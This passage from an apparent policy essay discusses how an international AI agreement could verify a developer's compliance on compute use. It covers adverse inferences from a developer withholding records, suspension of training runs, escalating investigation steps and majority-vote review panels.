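7. Calder may rebut the inference at any time with any reliable evidence, including records it had previously withheld. If the expert's answer clears Calder, the suspension ends the same day.
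8. A separate panel reviews the finding within 30 days, and the finding lapses unless the panel confirms it.

The inference in the fifth step is deliberately limited to one question about one set of chips, and it does not supply a number of operations beyond the threshold itself. If the body could not justify even this inference, it could still announce that it had been unable to verify compliance, or fine Calder for disobeying the order.

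The procedure would take at least ten days, which is too slow for a run in progress. The body should be able to suspend such a run when it sends the request. It should have to lift the suspension if it does not issue an order within a fixed time. Without that time limit, a government could slow a rival's developer just by making complaints.

Baker and colleagues propose a different series of responses for whenever a verifier has ambiguous evidence. The verifier would first ask for clarification. It could then investigate the suspicious site more intensively, for example by interviewing more employees or checking a larger sample of the computing. If that failed, it could use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows, such as letting more people inspect the developer's declarations directly. In extreme cases, it could demand that the developer switch off some or all of its chips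 during the investigation.

These steps have an advantage over the model procedure because they try to resolve the ambiguity with better evidence and never require the verifier to decide what a refusal means. Developers also have a reason to keep clear records, since a thorough investigation is expensive for them. An AI agreement could adopt most of these steps unchanged, and the model procedure's request and protected offer would fit into the early ones.

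But a developer that refuses to cooperate can block much of the series. Employees may decline interviews, and inspectors cannot examine Calder's declarations more closely if Calder will not show them the records. Baker and colleagues say that the more intrusive checks would need the developer's cooperation, but they do not work out when a refusal would justify a verifier in presuming a violation. The order, the warning and the limited inference are meant for such refusals.

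Baker and colleagues also suggest that when the evidence remains ambiguous, governments could impose part of a penalty, or the whole penalty with some probability. This would deter a developer from committing a serious violation through many small acts that each looked suspicious but not conclusive. But it would also regularly penalize innocent developers. If the body were 27 per cent confident that Calder was guilty and charged it 27 per cent of the fine, it would probably be fining an innocent company.

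For repeated refusals, a rising fine for disobeying orders would be fairer, because the body would know for certain that Calder had disobeyed.

None of this would help if the governments concerned could veto the result. Scher and colleagues' draft requires consensus for challenge inspections. If trigger findings required the same consensus, adverse inferences could in practice be drawn only against developers outside the United States and China. The panel that reviews a finding should therefore decide by majority, and members from the developer's country or the complaining country should not sit on the case.
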